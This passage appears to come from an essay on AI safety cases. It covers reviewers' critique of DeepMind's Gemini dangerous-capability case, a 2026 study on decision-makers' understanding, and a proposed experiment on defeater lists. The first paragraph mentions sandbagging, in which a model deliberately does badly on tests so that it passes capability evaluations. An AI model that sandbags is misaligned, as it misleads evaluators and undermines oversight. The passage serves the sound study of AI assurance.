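The reviewers then applied the reasoning behind the Bayes example to DeepMind's claims, but declined to give numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind hadn't ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A capable model that sandbagged would pass this kind of evaluation, so the test is less severe when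 the developer is less certain that its model can't sandbag.

DeepMind had called the defeaters of its safety case important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. They also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They thought this was especially important because DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities that the case said Gemini lacked.

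It is less clear how much the structured search for defeaters contributed. All six reviewers had first read the safety case on their own and written down their doubts, which already included many of the later findings. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety engineering noticed more problems right away. They had all just studied Assurance 2.0, which may have helped, but the early findings could equally mean that expertise matters more than method. The reviewers had also set out to show that the model wasn't safe to deploy, a stance Leveson recommends. That stance should reduce over-reliance, but nobody can tell from one review whether it would also lead people to reject sound safety cases.

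*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The safety case includes a table of defeaters, some still unresolved. The researchers worry that AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They devised tests of whether the decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the argument, but haven't yet given them to anyone.

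### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a list of defeaters helps reviewers judge a safety case. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose ways of calculating confidence in a safety case also seldom test them, and instead show one example in which the calculation gives a plausible result. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) still list the shortage of controlled experiments as a problem with such methods.

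An experiment on defeaters wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could plant flaws in half of a set of short safety cases, give some reviewers the cases with a list of defeaters and others the same cases without the list, and record which cases each group approves. They would need to report the results for sound and flawed cases separately.
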